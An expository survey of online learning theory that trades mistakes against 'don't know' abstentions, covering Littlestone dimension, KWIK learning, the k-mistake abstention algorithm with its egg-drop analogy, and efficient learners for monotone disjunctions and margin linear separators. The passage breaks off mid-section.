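# Trading mistakes against abstentions in online learning

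## Learning with mistakes only, or with "don't know" only (1988–2008)

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory in which a program, the learner, has no separate training phase. It receives examples one at a time, answers each on arrival, and can use what it learns about the right answers only on later examples. In the simplest version, every example has one of two labels, + or −, and the learner is judged by how many labels it gets wrong. A learner that may abstain can also answer "don't know", written ⊥. Someone else must then deal with the case, but this is often much less harmful than an error. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give the examples of fraud detection in card payments and medical diagnosis, where a wrong label does serious harm and a person can examine the cases on which the program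 abstains.

The central question is how many times a learner must abstain to keep its mistakes below a given number. Theorists began with the two extremes, studying learners that never abstain separately from learners that never make mistakes.

### The protocol

For example, a mail filter sorts messages into junk (+) and legitimate mail (−), and may also pass a message to a member of staff. Each round has three steps.

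1. An input x arrives, here a message.
2. The learner answers +, − or ⊥.
3. The learner sees the true label, or does not, depending on the feedback rule.

A mistake is a round in which the learner predicts a wrong label, and an abstention is a round in which it answers ⊥.

The setup so far doesn't connect the labels of past messages with those of future ones, so an opponent could declare every prediction wrong. The usual remedy is a hypothesis class H, a set of labelling rules that the learner knows beforehand. For the filter, H might contain the rule "junk if and only if the message contains this word" for each word in a dictionary. A sequence of labelled inputs is realizable if at least one rule in H agrees with all of its labels. Every result in this section assumes a realizable sequence.

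The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label the learner has used so far. If a message without the word "prize" turns out to be junk, the rule for "prize" drops out. The label of the next message is certain if all the remaining rules agree on it; otherwise both labels are still possible. The true rule never drops out, so the version space never becomes empty.

Three feedback rules occur in the literature. Under full feedback, the learner sees the true label after every round, including rounds where it abstains. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) mentions a processor that guesses which way a program will branch. Whether the processor guesses or waits, evaluating the branch condition soon shows the right answer. Under censored feedback, the learner sees the label only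 when it predicts. An example is a filter that moves doubtful messages into a quarantine folder nobody opens. Under feedback on request, the learner sees the label only when it abstains, as when a member of staff gives a verdict on each message the filter refers and nobody checks the rest.

In the 1988 and 2008 models discussed below, except one with random examples, an adversary picks both the inputs and the true rule, and the guarantees must hold for the worst choice. The learners are mostly deterministic, so the adversary can work out every answer in advance. Letting it choose each label after seeing the learner's answer, provided some hypothesis still fits, therefore gives it no extra power.

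### Counting mistakes only

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that must always predict. Its mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make over all input sequences and all true rules in H. The bound is strong because it holds for any order of inputs, but for the same reason it cannot be used to predict when the mistakes will occur. The adversary may repeat one familiar message a thousand times before showing a new one.

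The obvious strategy is to pick any hypothesis in the version space and predict with it. Every mistake removes at least the hypothesis that made the prediction, and the true one always survives, so there can be at most |H| − 1 mistakes. Majority vote does much better. The learner lets every hypothesis in the version space vote on the label of the new input and predicts the label with more votes, breaking ties either way. If the prediction is wrong, every hypothesis that voted for it leaves, and those are at least half of the version space. After M mistakes at most |H|/2^M hypotheses remain. At least one must remain, so 2^M ≤ |H|, which gives

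M ≤ log₂|H|.

With 2^20 = 1,048,576 hypotheses, majority vote makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence. Littlestone's paper calls this the halving algorithm and traces versions of it to Barzdin and Freivald in 1972, Mitchell in 1982 and Angluin in 1987. The proof uses only the labels from rounds where the learner erred, so the same bound holds for a learner that ignores the rounds it predicted correctly.

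Majority vote is not always the best strategy, though. Littlestone constructed a counterexample with nine rules on eight inputs. Five of the rules assign + to a single input each, a different one of the first five inputs. The other four rules all assign + to the sixth input, and between them they label the seventh and eighth inputs in all four possible ways. If the sixth input comes first, the vote is five to four for −. If the truth is +, four rules survive, and the adversary can force an error on both the seventh and eighth inputs, for three mistakes in all. A learner that answers + on the sixth input never makes more than two, because a mistake there leaves only the first five rules, which allow just one more. The number of remaining hypotheses is therefore too crude a guide, and a learner should consider how many mistakes they still allow.

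### The Littlestone dimension

Zhang and Chaudhuri show how to measure that trouble with four threshold rules h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ on whole numbers, where hᵢ assigns + to x exactly when x ≤ i. The adversary begins with the input 3 and declares the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. If the true label is −, only h₁ and h₂ remain consistent with it, and they disagree about the input 2. If the true label is +, only h₃ and h₄ remain, and they disagree about the input 4. In either case, the adversary can declare the learner's answer wrong again on the second input.

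| True label of 3 | Next input | Its true label | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | 2 | − | h₁ |
| − | 2 | + | h₂ |
| + | 4 | − | h₃ |
| + | 4 | + | h₄ |

This plan can be drawn as a binary tree with inputs at the branching points, labels on the branches and a hypothesis at the end of every path. Littlestone called this a mistake tree. If the tree is complete, meaning every path has the same length m, the adversary can force m mistakes by always following the branch that contradicts the learner. The Littlestone dimension of H, written Ldim(H), is the depth of the deepest complete mistake tree for H. The four thresholds have Littlestone dimension 2, because the tree above has depth 2 and majority vote makes at most log₂ 4 = 2 mistakes. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) introduced the name "Littlestone dimension". Littlestone's own term was the optimal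 mistake bound.

The quantity deserves that older name, because a learner exists that never makes more than Ldim(H) mistakes. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm splits the version space on each input into the hypotheses that answer + and those that answer −, computes the Littlestone dimension of each part, and predicts the label whose part has the larger one. Say the version space has dimension m. The two parts cannot both have dimension m, since the adversary could then join their two trees under the current input and get a tree of depth m + 1. So the part with the smaller dimension has at most m − 1, and a mistake leaves the learner with exactly that part. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, and at dimension 0 a single hypothesis remains and no further mistake is possible. For a finite class the same reasoning gives a recurrence:

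Ldim(H) = 1 + max over x of min over y of Ldim(H[x, y]),

where x runs over the inputs on which H disagrees, y over the two labels, H[x, y] is the set of hypotheses that give x the label y, and a single hypothesis has dimension 0.

A learner that randomizes its predictions can at best halve the expected number of mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues note that an adversary that follows a random path down the deepest tree still forces Ldim(H)/2 mistakes in expectation.

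### Answering only when certain

In the same year as Littlestone's paper, Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, asked for a program that is never wrong. Their learner studies a batch of random examples and then outputs a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if every "Yes" and "No" is correct. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets that condition without learning anything, so they also required that, with high probability over the examples, the program abstain on only a small fraction of future inputs.

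In their method, a teacher breaks a complicated concept into simple steps and teaches them one at a time. For each step, the learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the examples and predicts only when they all agree. One of their illustrations is the tax rule for who counts as a dependent. An underage great-great-great-granddaughter is too rare a case to have appeared among the examples, so the program should abstain rather than misclassify her. All of this assumes that the inputs are random. The fraction of abstentions is measured under the distribution that supplied the examples, and an adversary free to choose the inputs could present the rare cases every time.

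Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK), applied the ban on mistakes to the adversarial setting. The adversary picks the inputs, and the learner may answer ⊥. It sees the label only when it does so, which is feedback on request. A single wrong prediction fails the run, and the aim is to bound the number of abstentions. The general definition also covers numerical outputs and noisy observations, and it permits some error and a small probability of failure. With two labels and no noise, the requirement reduces to making no mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK with full feedback as the case in which a mistake has an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one.

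The motivation came from reinforcement learning, where a program's own choices decide which data it sees. In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network and looks for the cheapest route. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The agent first tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits weights to the costs it has seen. The fitted weights are consistent with the data but predict a cost of 14 for the top route, which actually costs 12. The agent therefore stays on the middle route and never makes the observation that would correct its guess. A learner that tracks what its data determine would notice that one link on the top route has features that no combination of the observed links can reproduce. It would treat that link's cost as unknown and try the top route to find out.

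The basic KWIK learner for a finite class H is the enumeration algorithm. It keeps the version space and predicts when all the surviving hypotheses agree on the new input. Otherwise it abstains, receives the label and deletes the hypotheses that predicted a different label. Its predictions are never wrong, because the true hypothesis is among those that agree. It abstains only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so each abstention eliminates at least one. The version space starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps the true one, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

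Li and colleagues illustrate the bound with a bar that has n regulars, one of whom starts fights while another prevents them. A fight breaks out exactly when the instigator is present and the peacemaker is not. With ten regulars, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner can avoid every mistake with at most 89 abstentions, although there are 1,024 possible groups of guests. Majority vote would make at most 6 mistakes, since log₂ 90 is about 6.5. The bound of 89 is loose, because whenever the 90 assignments disagree about a group, at least nine of them predict each outcome, so the first abstention rules out at least nine.

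For some other classes the bound is exact. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that this holds if every set of two or more hypotheses from H has some input on which exactly one member disagrees with the rest. The adversary keeps presenting such inputs and always gives the label that the rest predict, so each abstention removes only one hypothesis. Thresholds satisfy the condition. With the four rules above, the inputs 2, 3 and 4, all with true label +, remove h₁, h₂ and h₃ in turn. The learner abstains three times, whereas a learner that always predicts would make two mistakes.

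The enumeration algorithm's guarantee also depends on the feedback rule. The algorithm already knows the label whenever it predicts, so it needs to see labels only after it abstains. Full feedback and feedback on request therefore give the same bound of |H| − 1. Under censored feedback, a learner that may never err has no finite bound on its abstentions. It can predict only where the version space agrees, and the labels it sees there remove no hypothesis, so the adversary can repeat one disputed input forever and make the learner abstain every time.

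### One mistake or a million abstentions

Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner that abstains at most B times can be turned into one that makes at most B mistakes by having it guess whenever it would have abstained. A learner that is forbidden to make mistakes must therefore allow for at least as many abstentions as the Littlestone dimension. It may need far more, and the simplest example is the class of singletons.

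The inputs are strings of n bits, and each hypothesis assigns + to one string and − to all the others, so there are 2^n hypotheses. A learner that may err can answer − until the special string appears. It makes at most one mistake, because seeing that string reveals the rule. A learner that may not err must abstain on each new string, since any string it has not yet seen might be the special one. The adversary can force 2^n − 1 abstentions by showing it new strings and labeling each of them −. Only one candidate then remains, so the learner knows the answer by elimination.

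For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 abstentions, compared with one mistake. If the mail filter faced this class, where a single 20-bit pattern marks a message as junk, it could let everything through and be wrong about one message. If it had to be right every time, it might have to refer more than a million messages to its member of staff, which would take just under two years of nonstop work at one minute per message.

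Li and colleagues report the same kind of gap for conjunctions (rules that assign + when every condition on a list holds) as for singletons. With n Boolean variables, n + 1 mistakes suffice to learn a conjunction, while a KWIK learner may need to abstain a number of times that grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2). Since allowing one mistake removes the need to abstain on the singleton class, Sayedi and colleagues proposed allowing the learner a small number of mistakes and minimising its abstentions within that limit.

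### Thresholds, and the limits of both models

Both bounds so far, log₂|H| and |H| − 1, are infinite when the class H is infinite, so they guarantee nothing. The Littlestone dimension of an infinite class can still be finite, but for some very simple classes it is infinite.

The standard measure of complexity for random inputs is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). A class shatters a set of m points if its hypotheses label those points in all 2^m possible ways. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It never exceeds the Littlestone dimension: the adversary can turn a shattered set into a complete mistake tree by placing the first point at the root, the second at every branching point of the next level, and so on. Blanchard and colleagues recall that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning when the inputs are independent draws from one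 fixed distribution. Against an adversary, a finite mistake bound requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. For each real number a, let the hypothesis h_a assign + to x exactly when x ≤ a. The VC dimension is 1 because the class shatters any single point but no pair, since no threshold assigns − to the smaller point and + to the larger. In their lecture notes *Online Learning*, Sutherland and Hu (2025) use bisection to prove that the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The adversary keeps track of an interval in which the true threshold may still lie, at first from 0 to 1. Each round, it presents the midpoint and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the true label is −, the threshold lies in the left half, and if it is +, in the right half. After 20 rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes and the interval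 is about a millionth of its original length, but it still contains infinitely many thresholds, so the adversary can continue indefinitely.

Allowing the learner to abstain does not help. If a learner could keep the sum of its mistakes and abstentions finite on this class, it could guess whenever it would have abstained and so have a finite mistake bound, which the bisection rules out.

Random inputs greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Suppose that the true threshold is fixed in advance, that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and that the learner abstains whenever the thresholds in its version space disagree on the label. After t labelled inputs, the learner abstains on a new one only if it lies closer to the true threshold than every earlier input on its side. At most two of the t + 1 inputs can be the closest on their sides, and each of the t + 1 is equally likely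 to have come last, so the probability of abstaining is at most 2/(t + 1). Over 1,000 rounds, the learner makes no mistakes and the expected number of abstentions is at most about 14, whereas an adversary could force an abstention on every round.

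## A few permitted mistakes and far fewer abstentions (2010)

Sayedi and colleagues proposed a model in which the learner has a mistake budget k, the largest number of mistakes it may make over the whole sequence. The learner tries to abstain as rarely as possible within that budget. As before, the sequence is realizable and an adversary picks the inputs and the true rule. Feedback is full, so the learner always knows how many mistakes it has left.

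The budget of k mistakes does not grow with the length of the sequence. A mail filter with k = 2 may mislabel two messages, whether it handles a thousand or a billion. With k = 0 the model becomes KWIK with full feedback, and once k reaches log₂|H|, majority vote stays within the budget without abstaining. The interesting budgets are between these extremes. Sayedi and colleagues describe the model both as a relaxation of KWIK and as a way to replace some of an ordinary online learner's mistakes with abstentions, which presumably do less harm. Zhang and Chaudhuri later named it the k-SZB model, after the initials of its three inventors.

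### One permitted mistake

The enumeration algorithm from the KWIK model abstains on every disagreement, even if 999,999 rules predict − and only one predicts +. If the true label is −, the abstention eliminates just one rule out of a million. A learner that is allowed one mistake can instead follow the majority when the minority is this small. If the majority is wrong, only the minority remains, and the learner can run enumeration on it with few abstentions.

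When the minority is large, a mistake would use up the budget and still leave many candidates. But an abstention is now good value, because it eliminates a large group of hypotheses whichever label is true. The algorithm for k = 1 puts the dividing line at √|H|:

1. Count the hypotheses in the version space that answer + on the new input and those that answer −.
2. If the smaller group has at least √|H| members, abstain. Otherwise predict the label of the larger group.
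3. See the true label and delete every hypothesis that disagrees with it.
4. After a mistake, switch to enumeration and abstain on every disagreement.

The abstentions before and after the mistake can be bounded separately. Before the mistake, each abstention deletes at least √|H| hypotheses, since both groups are at least that large. The version space starts with |H| hypotheses and never becomes empty, so there are fewer than √|H| of these abstentions. The mistake leaves only the minority, which had fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and enumeration abstains fewer times than the number of hypotheses it starts with. The total is therefore below 2√|H|.

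With a million hypotheses, the learner ignores any minority of fewer than 1,000 and abstains fewer than 2,000 times. If the staff member who handles the mail filter's referred messages spends one minute on each, the work would take at most 33 hours instead of almost two years.

The algorithm often does better than its bound. On the singletons, for example, the minority never has more than one member, so the learner never abstains.

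### The egg-dropping puzzle

Sayedi and colleagues noticed that their problem resembles an old puzzle. Someone has two identical eggs and must find the highest floor of a tall building from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few drops as possible in the worst case. An egg that survives a drop is undamaged and can be reused until it breaks. An egg that breaks at one floor would also break at every higher floor.

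With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs, the first can skip floors, but if it breaks, the second must check the skipped floors one by one. Large steps reach the top quickly but leave many floors to check, while small steps leave fewer floors to check but take longer to reach the top. In *Egg Problems*, Gasarch works through a building of 100 floors, where steps of ten floors can take 19 drops, nine to reach floor 90 and ten for the floors above it.

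The parts of the puzzle correspond to those of the learning problem as follows.

| Puzzle | Learner |
|---|---|
| \|H\| floors | \|H\| hypotheses |
| An egg breaks and leaves only the skipped floors to check | A mistake leaves only the minority |
| An egg survives and rules out the floors up to that point | An abstention eliminates at least as many hypotheses as the minority had |
| One egg left, so the search goes floor by floor | No mistakes left, so the learner uses enumeration |
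| k + 1 eggs | k permitted mistakes |

The person gets an extra egg because the last one can break without ruining the search. By then the person has tested every lower floor, so the break gives the answer. The learner gets the answer without making a mistake, when an abstention leaves only one hypothesis.

One difference is that the person in the puzzle chooses the floor and then waits for the result, whereas in the learning problem the adversary chooses how the version space splits and the learner chooses how to respond. The same balance decides both. Gasarch writes D(e, n) for the number of drops that e eggs need on n floors and gives the recurrence

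D(e, n) = 1 + min over i of max{D(e − 1, i), D(e, n − i)},

where i is the floor of the first drop. A higher i makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the best floor is close to the point where the two are equal. The learner makes the same comparison between what would remain after a mistake and what would remain after an abstention. It follows the majority when the first is easier to finish and abstains when the second is.

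In the puzzle, shrinking the step by one floor after each drop works better than taking equal steps, and reduces Gasarch's worst case from 19 drops to 14. If the first egg breaks on a late drop, many drops have already been used, so fewer floors should remain to check. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) gives the schedule for 36 floors, in which the first egg is dropped from floors 8, 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36 until it breaks. Seven floors remain to check if it breaks at floor 8, and six if it breaks one drop later at floor 15, so no outcome takes more than eight drops.

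The learner can lower its threshold in the same way. With 36 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, it first abstains only if the minority has at least 8 members, and it lowers this threshold by one after each abstention until it reaches 3. Six abstentions eliminate at least 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 33 hypotheses, so at most three remain. A minority among three has at most one member, so the learner can follow the majority from then on, and a mistake would leave only the true rule. A mistake before any abstention leaves at most seven hypotheses, which the learner can resolve by enumeration with six abstentions. A mistake after the first abstention leaves at most six, which takes five more abstentions. The total never exceeds six, while the fixed threshold of √36 = 6 guarantees only a total below 12.

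In general, a learner that wants to abstain at most m times starts with a threshold of m + 2 and lowers it by one after each abstention. This works for up to 1 + 2 + … + (m + 2) hypotheses. The sum is about m²/2, so m is about √(2|H|), as Sayedi and colleagues state for a moving threshold. For a million hypotheses, the moving threshold gives at most 1,412 abstentions, compared with 2,000 for the fixed threshold.

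### Any number of permitted mistakes

The general algorithm goes back to fixed thresholds, which are easier to analyse. Let j be the number of mistakes the learner has left and P the version space. At the start, and again after every mistake, the learner computes the threshold

s = |P|^(j/(j+1)).

Until its next mistake, it abstains whenever the minority has at least s members and otherwise follows the majority. For j = 1 the threshold is the square root from before. For j = 0 it is |P|⁰ = 1, so the learner abstains on every disagreement, as enumeration requires. (In their general version, Sayedi and colleagues print "more than s" instead of "at least s". Taken literally, this would let a learner with no mistakes left bet against a minority of one.)

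The exponent comes from the same trade-off as the step size in the puzzle. Suppose the version space has n members and the learner may make j more mistakes. With threshold s, the learner abstains at most n/s times before the next mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than s hypotheses and j − 1 permitted mistakes. If the bound holds for j − 1, the remaining hypotheses require at most j·s^(1/j) further abstentions. Cao, Chen and Miller (2026), in *Egg Drop Problems*, minimise this sum, n/s + j·s^(1/j), to find the best equal step for the first egg. The sum's derivative is zero when n/s² = s^(1/j − 1), which gives s = n^(j/(j+1)).

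The claim is that the learner makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most

(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1))

times. The mistake limit holds because a learner with j = 0 predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. The proof for the abstentions is by induction on the number of mistakes left.

- **No mistakes left.** Enumeration on n hypotheses abstains at most n − 1 times, which is less than 1·n¹.
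- **j mistakes left.** Assume the bound for j − 1. Before the next mistake, each abstention deletes at least s = n^(j/(j+1)) hypotheses, so there are at most n/s = n^(1/(j+1)) of them. After the mistake, fewer than s hypotheses remain, and by assumption they cause at most j·s^(1/j) = j·n^(1/(j+1)) further abstentions. The two parts add up to (j + 1)·n^(1/(j+1)).

Setting j = k and n = |H| gives the claim. The k mistakes divide the sequence into k + 1 stretches, and the proof allots |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions to each. Cao and colleagues use the same induction to prove the matching result for the puzzle, that e eggs and N floors need at most e·N^(1/e) drops, rounded up. They add that equal steps are close to optimal but can be slightly worse than shrinking ones.

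### What each mistake saves

For a class of one million hypotheses, the bounds are as follows.

| Permitted mistakes (k) | Smallest minority that makes the learner abstain at the start | Bound on abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 60 |
| 19 | about 501,000 | about 40 |

The first permitted mistake lowers the bound by almost 998,000 abstentions, the second by another 1,700, and the next three together by only 240. The reductions shrink because the exponent 1/(k + 1) falls from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/3, but changes less and less after that. A learner allowed no mistakes has to abstain even when only one hypothesis disagrees with the rest, so the adversary can make it eliminate the hypotheses one at a time. With one permitted mistake, the learner can ignore small minorities and abstain only when doing so eliminates at least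 a thousand hypotheses. Further permitted mistakes raise that minimum, but the number of abstentions is already small.

The formula fails in the last row. Majority vote never abstains and makes at most 19 mistakes on a million hypotheses, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9, but the formula still gives about 40 abstentions. It reaches its lowest value, between 37 and 38, at k = 13 and then rises, although allowing more mistakes can never force a learner to abstain more.

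The algorithm itself does not have this defect. With k = 19, the first threshold is about 501,000, and a minority of a million hypotheses cannot exceed 500,000, so the learner follows the majority. A mistake leaves at most 500,000 hypotheses and lowers the threshold to about 250,600, which is again more than half of them. The same happens after every later mistake, so the algorithm behaves exactly like majority vote. The looseness comes from the proof, which allows about two abstentions in each of the 20 stretches even though none can occur.

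For some classes, however, the algorithm abstains more than necessary, because it uses only the sizes of the two groups. One example is Littlestone's nine rules, which a learner can handle with two mistakes and no abstentions. With k = 2, the first threshold is 9^(2/3), or about 4.3, so the algorithm follows the five-to-four majority on the sixth input. If that is a mistake, the threshold drops to 2, and the algorithm abstains on the seventh input, which splits the four remaining rules evenly. Finding the smallest number of abstentions for a particular class requires a measure of its structure, which Zhang and Chaudhuri supplied in 2016.

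### The cost of counting votes

The method's main weakness is its running time. Before each answer, the learner has to compute the label that every hypothesis in the version space gives, so the work grows in proportion to |H|. A computer can easily evaluate a million hypotheses per message, but natural classes quickly become much larger. Suppose that a message is junk if it contains at least one word from a secret list chosen from n known words. Such rules are called monotone disjunctions, and there are 2^n of them, one for each possible list.

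For n = 100, majority vote might make 100 mistakes. The general algorithm with k = 50 halves that number but adds at most about 200 abstentions, or four for every mistake it avoids. This would be a worthwhile trade for many applications, but the class has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ rules, and a computer that counted a billion votes per second would need about 40 trillion years to answer the first message. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) states that the algorithm takes time on the order of 2^n per answer on this class.

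Sayedi and colleagues call the algorithm "general, though inefficient". The abstention bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its (k + 1)-th root, but the running time depends on the full number. A practical learner therefore has to compare the two groups, or find a substitute for their sizes, without listing the hypotheses. Sayedi and colleagues did this for monotone disjunctions and linear separators.

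## Fast algorithms for disjunctions and linear separators (2010–2013)

A monotone disjunction is an "or" of some of n yes-or-no variables x₁, …, xₙ, such as x₂ ∨ x₅. "Monotone" means that no variable is negated. The variables in the disjunction are called relevant, and an input contains a variable if it sets that variable to 1. The mail filter's rule is a monotone disjunction in which each variable stands for a word and the relevant variables are the words on the secret list. Because the rule is monotone, adding a word to a suspicious message can't make it acceptable.

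Sayedi and colleagues chose monotone disjunctions partly because results about them carry over to other classes. A disjunction with negations becomes monotone if we add a new variable for the negation of each original one, which doubles the number of variables, n. A conjunction is false exactly when at least one of its conditions is false, so learning a conjunction is equivalent to learning a disjunction of the negated conditions.

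A learner that must always predict can learn monotone disjunctions quickly. It keeps a list of variables that might be in the disjunction, initially all n, and predicts + if any listed variable is true in the input and − otherwise. Relevant variables never leave the list, so a − prediction is always correct. When a + prediction is wrong, the learner removes every listed variable that is true in the input. Each mistake therefore removes at least one variable, so the learner makes at most n mistakes. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer without abstaining, because an adversary can present n inputs, each with a different single variable true, and declare every prediction wrong.

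### Three pools of variables

To reduce the mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues sort the variables into three pools: relevant, irrelevant and undecided. All n variables start as undecided. The learner treats each input as follows.

1. If the input contains a variable from the relevant pool, answer +.
2. If it contains only variables from the irrelevant pool, answer −.
3. Otherwise, count the undecided variables it contains. If there are two or more, answer +. If there is exactly one, abstain.

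The answers in steps 1 and 2 are certain, so a mistake can occur only when the learner answers + in step 3 and the true label is −. Every undecided variable in the input must then be irrelevant, and the learner moves them all to the irrelevant pool. After an abstention, the label shows whether the single undecided variable is relevant. After a correct + in step 3, at least one of the undecided variables in the input is relevant, but the learner cannot tell which, so it leaves the pools unchanged.

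The count in step 3 replaces the vote and takes less computation. If an input contains u undecided variables and none from the relevant pool, then 1/2^u of the ways to settle the undecided variables give the label −. When u = 1, the vote is tied and the learner abstains. When u = 2, only a quarter give −, so the learner predicts the majority label, +.

The proof is a short counting argument. Each mistake removes at least two variables from the undecided pool, each abstention removes one, and removed variables never return. If the learner makes M mistakes and abstains A times, then 2M + A ≤ n. So M is at most n/2, and the learner abstains at most n − 2M times.

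Here is a run on six variables, where the true rule is x₂ ∨ x₅.

| Input contains | Undecided among them | Answer | True label | Undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃ | x₁, x₃ | + (mistake) | − | x₂, x₄, x₅, x₆ |
| x₂, x₄ | x₂, x₄ | + | + | x₂, x₄, x₅, x₆ |
| x₁, x₂ | x₂ | ⊥ | + | x₄, x₅, x₆ |
| x₂, x₆ | x₆ | + (certain) | + | x₄, x₅, x₆ |
| x₄, x₆ | x₄, x₆ | + (mistake) | − | x₅ |
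| x₃, x₅ | x₅ | ⊥ | + | none |

The learner makes two mistakes and abstains twice, which uses up the whole allowance of 2·2 + 2 = 6, and it is always right after that.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what an abstention costs. Suppose that n = 100, a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.3. The total is at most

M + 0.3·(100 − 2M) = 30 + 0.4M,

and since M cannot exceed 50, the worst case is a cost of 50. The adversary can reach it by presenting the variables in 50 separate pairs and labelling every pair −. A learner that never abstains can be made to pay 100. The adversary does this with one variable at a time, and the same inputs would cost the three-pool learner only 30. At an abstention price above one half, the single variables become the worse attack, with a total cost of 100 times the price. Sayedi and colleagues point out that mistakes and abstentions together never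 exceed n, so the algorithm's worst-case cost is below n whenever an abstention is cheaper than a mistake.

The figure of 100 applies when any number of variables may be relevant. *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* describes Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which never abstains and makes far fewer mistakes when only a few variables are relevant. Winnow gives every variable a weight of 1 and answers + when the weights of the variables in the input add up to more than a threshold. After a wrong +, it sets those weights to zero, and after a wrong −, it multiplies them by a fixed factor. If at most r of the n variables are relevant, it makes at most 2r log₂ n + 2 mistakes. With 100 variables, this bound is 41 mistakes for three relevant variables, which is better than the three-pool learner's guarantee of 50, and 55 for four, which is worse.

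### Remembering pairs

When the three-pool learner correctly answers + on two undecided variables, at least one of them must be relevant, but the learner has no pool for recording this. The next algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues adds a pool of pairs, each known to include a relevant variable, and makes at most n/3 mistakes.

An input that contains both members of a pair is certainly +. On an uncertain input, the learner answers + if the input contains at least three undecided variables, or if it contains one member of a pair together with an undecided variable or a member of another pair. Otherwise it abstains. If it abstains on an input with two undecided variables and the label is +, those two variables become a pair.

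Every mistake now settles at least three variables. If the input contained three undecided variables, the label − shows that all three are irrelevant. If it contained one member of a pair and some other unsettled variable, the label shows that those two are irrelevant, so the other member of the pair must be relevant. Since there are only n variables, the algorithm makes at most n/3 mistakes.

Sayedi and colleagues state that the learner abstains at most 3n/2 − 3M times. They allow n − 3M abstentions that settle a variable and n/2 that form a pair. The n/2 limit holds only if no variable joins two pairs, but a variable can. If the learner finds that one member of a pair is relevant, it learns nothing about the other, which returns to the undecided pool and can be paired again. With three variables, all relevant, the adversary can present {x₁, x₂}, {x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₂} and {x₃}. The learner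 abstains all five times, although the stated limit is 4.5.

A different count fixes the bound but makes it slightly weaker. Each undecided variable gets 2 points and each pair gets 3 points in total, so the run starts with 2n points. Forming a pair turns 4 points into 3, and finding one member of a pair relevant turns 3 into 2. Every other abstention loses more than one point, and every mistake loses at least five. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore abstains at most 2n − 5M times, which is still linear in n.

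The correction changes which algorithm is preferable when an abstention counts as 0.3 of a mistake. With n = 100 and M mistakes, remembering pairs has a total penalty of at most M + 0.3·(200 − 5M) = 60 − 0.5M, which is never more than 60. An adversary can force a penalty close to 60 by extending the three-variable sequence to all 100 variables, so remembering pairs is worse than the three-pool method. It has the better guarantee only if an abstention counts as less than a quarter of a mistake. At a tenth of a mistake, for instance, its worst-case penalty is 36.5, compared with 50 for the three-pool method.

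### Linear separators with a margin

A linear separator takes an input vector x of p numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and assigns the label + exactly when the sum is positive. This condition is written w·x > 0, where w is the vector of weights. In a mail filter of this type, the numbers in x might be how often certain words occur in a message.

There are infinitely many weight vectors, and without a further condition the adversary can force infinitely many mistakes. In two dimensions, for example, inputs of length 1 lie on a circle, separators act like thresholds on an arc of it, and the bisection attack works as before. Sayedi and colleagues therefore assume that all inputs have length 1 and that some weight vector w* of length 1 labels them all correctly with margin γ. This means that |w*·x| ≥ γ for every input x, so every input is at least a distance γ from the boundary.

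Their learner works like the general threshold algorithm, except that it measures volume instead of counting hypotheses. It starts with all weight vectors whose coordinates lie between −(1 + γ/√p) and 1 + γ/√p, which fill a cube of volume (2 + 2γ/√p)^p. Each label cuts this region with a plane, and the learner keeps one side.

The counting argument relied on the fact that the true hypothesis always survives. A single vector has no volume, so here the margin has to supply some. If each coordinate of w* changes by less than γ/√p, the whole vector moves by less than γ, and so w·x changes by less than γ for every input. No label flips. A small cube around w*, of volume (2γ/√p)^p, therefore survives the whole sequence. Let R be the initial volume divided by this final lower bound:

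R = ((2 + 2γ/√p) / (2γ/√p))^p = (1 + √p/γ)^p.

The paper inverts the ratio in one place, but the bounds make sense only with the larger volume in the numerator. R now replaces |H|. A learner that always follows the larger volume halves the region with every mistake, so it makes at most log₂ R mistakes.

To make at most k mistakes (k ≥ 1), the learner sets C = R^(1/k). If the smaller side of the cut holds at most a 1/C share of the current volume, the learner predicts the label of the larger side. Otherwise it abstains.

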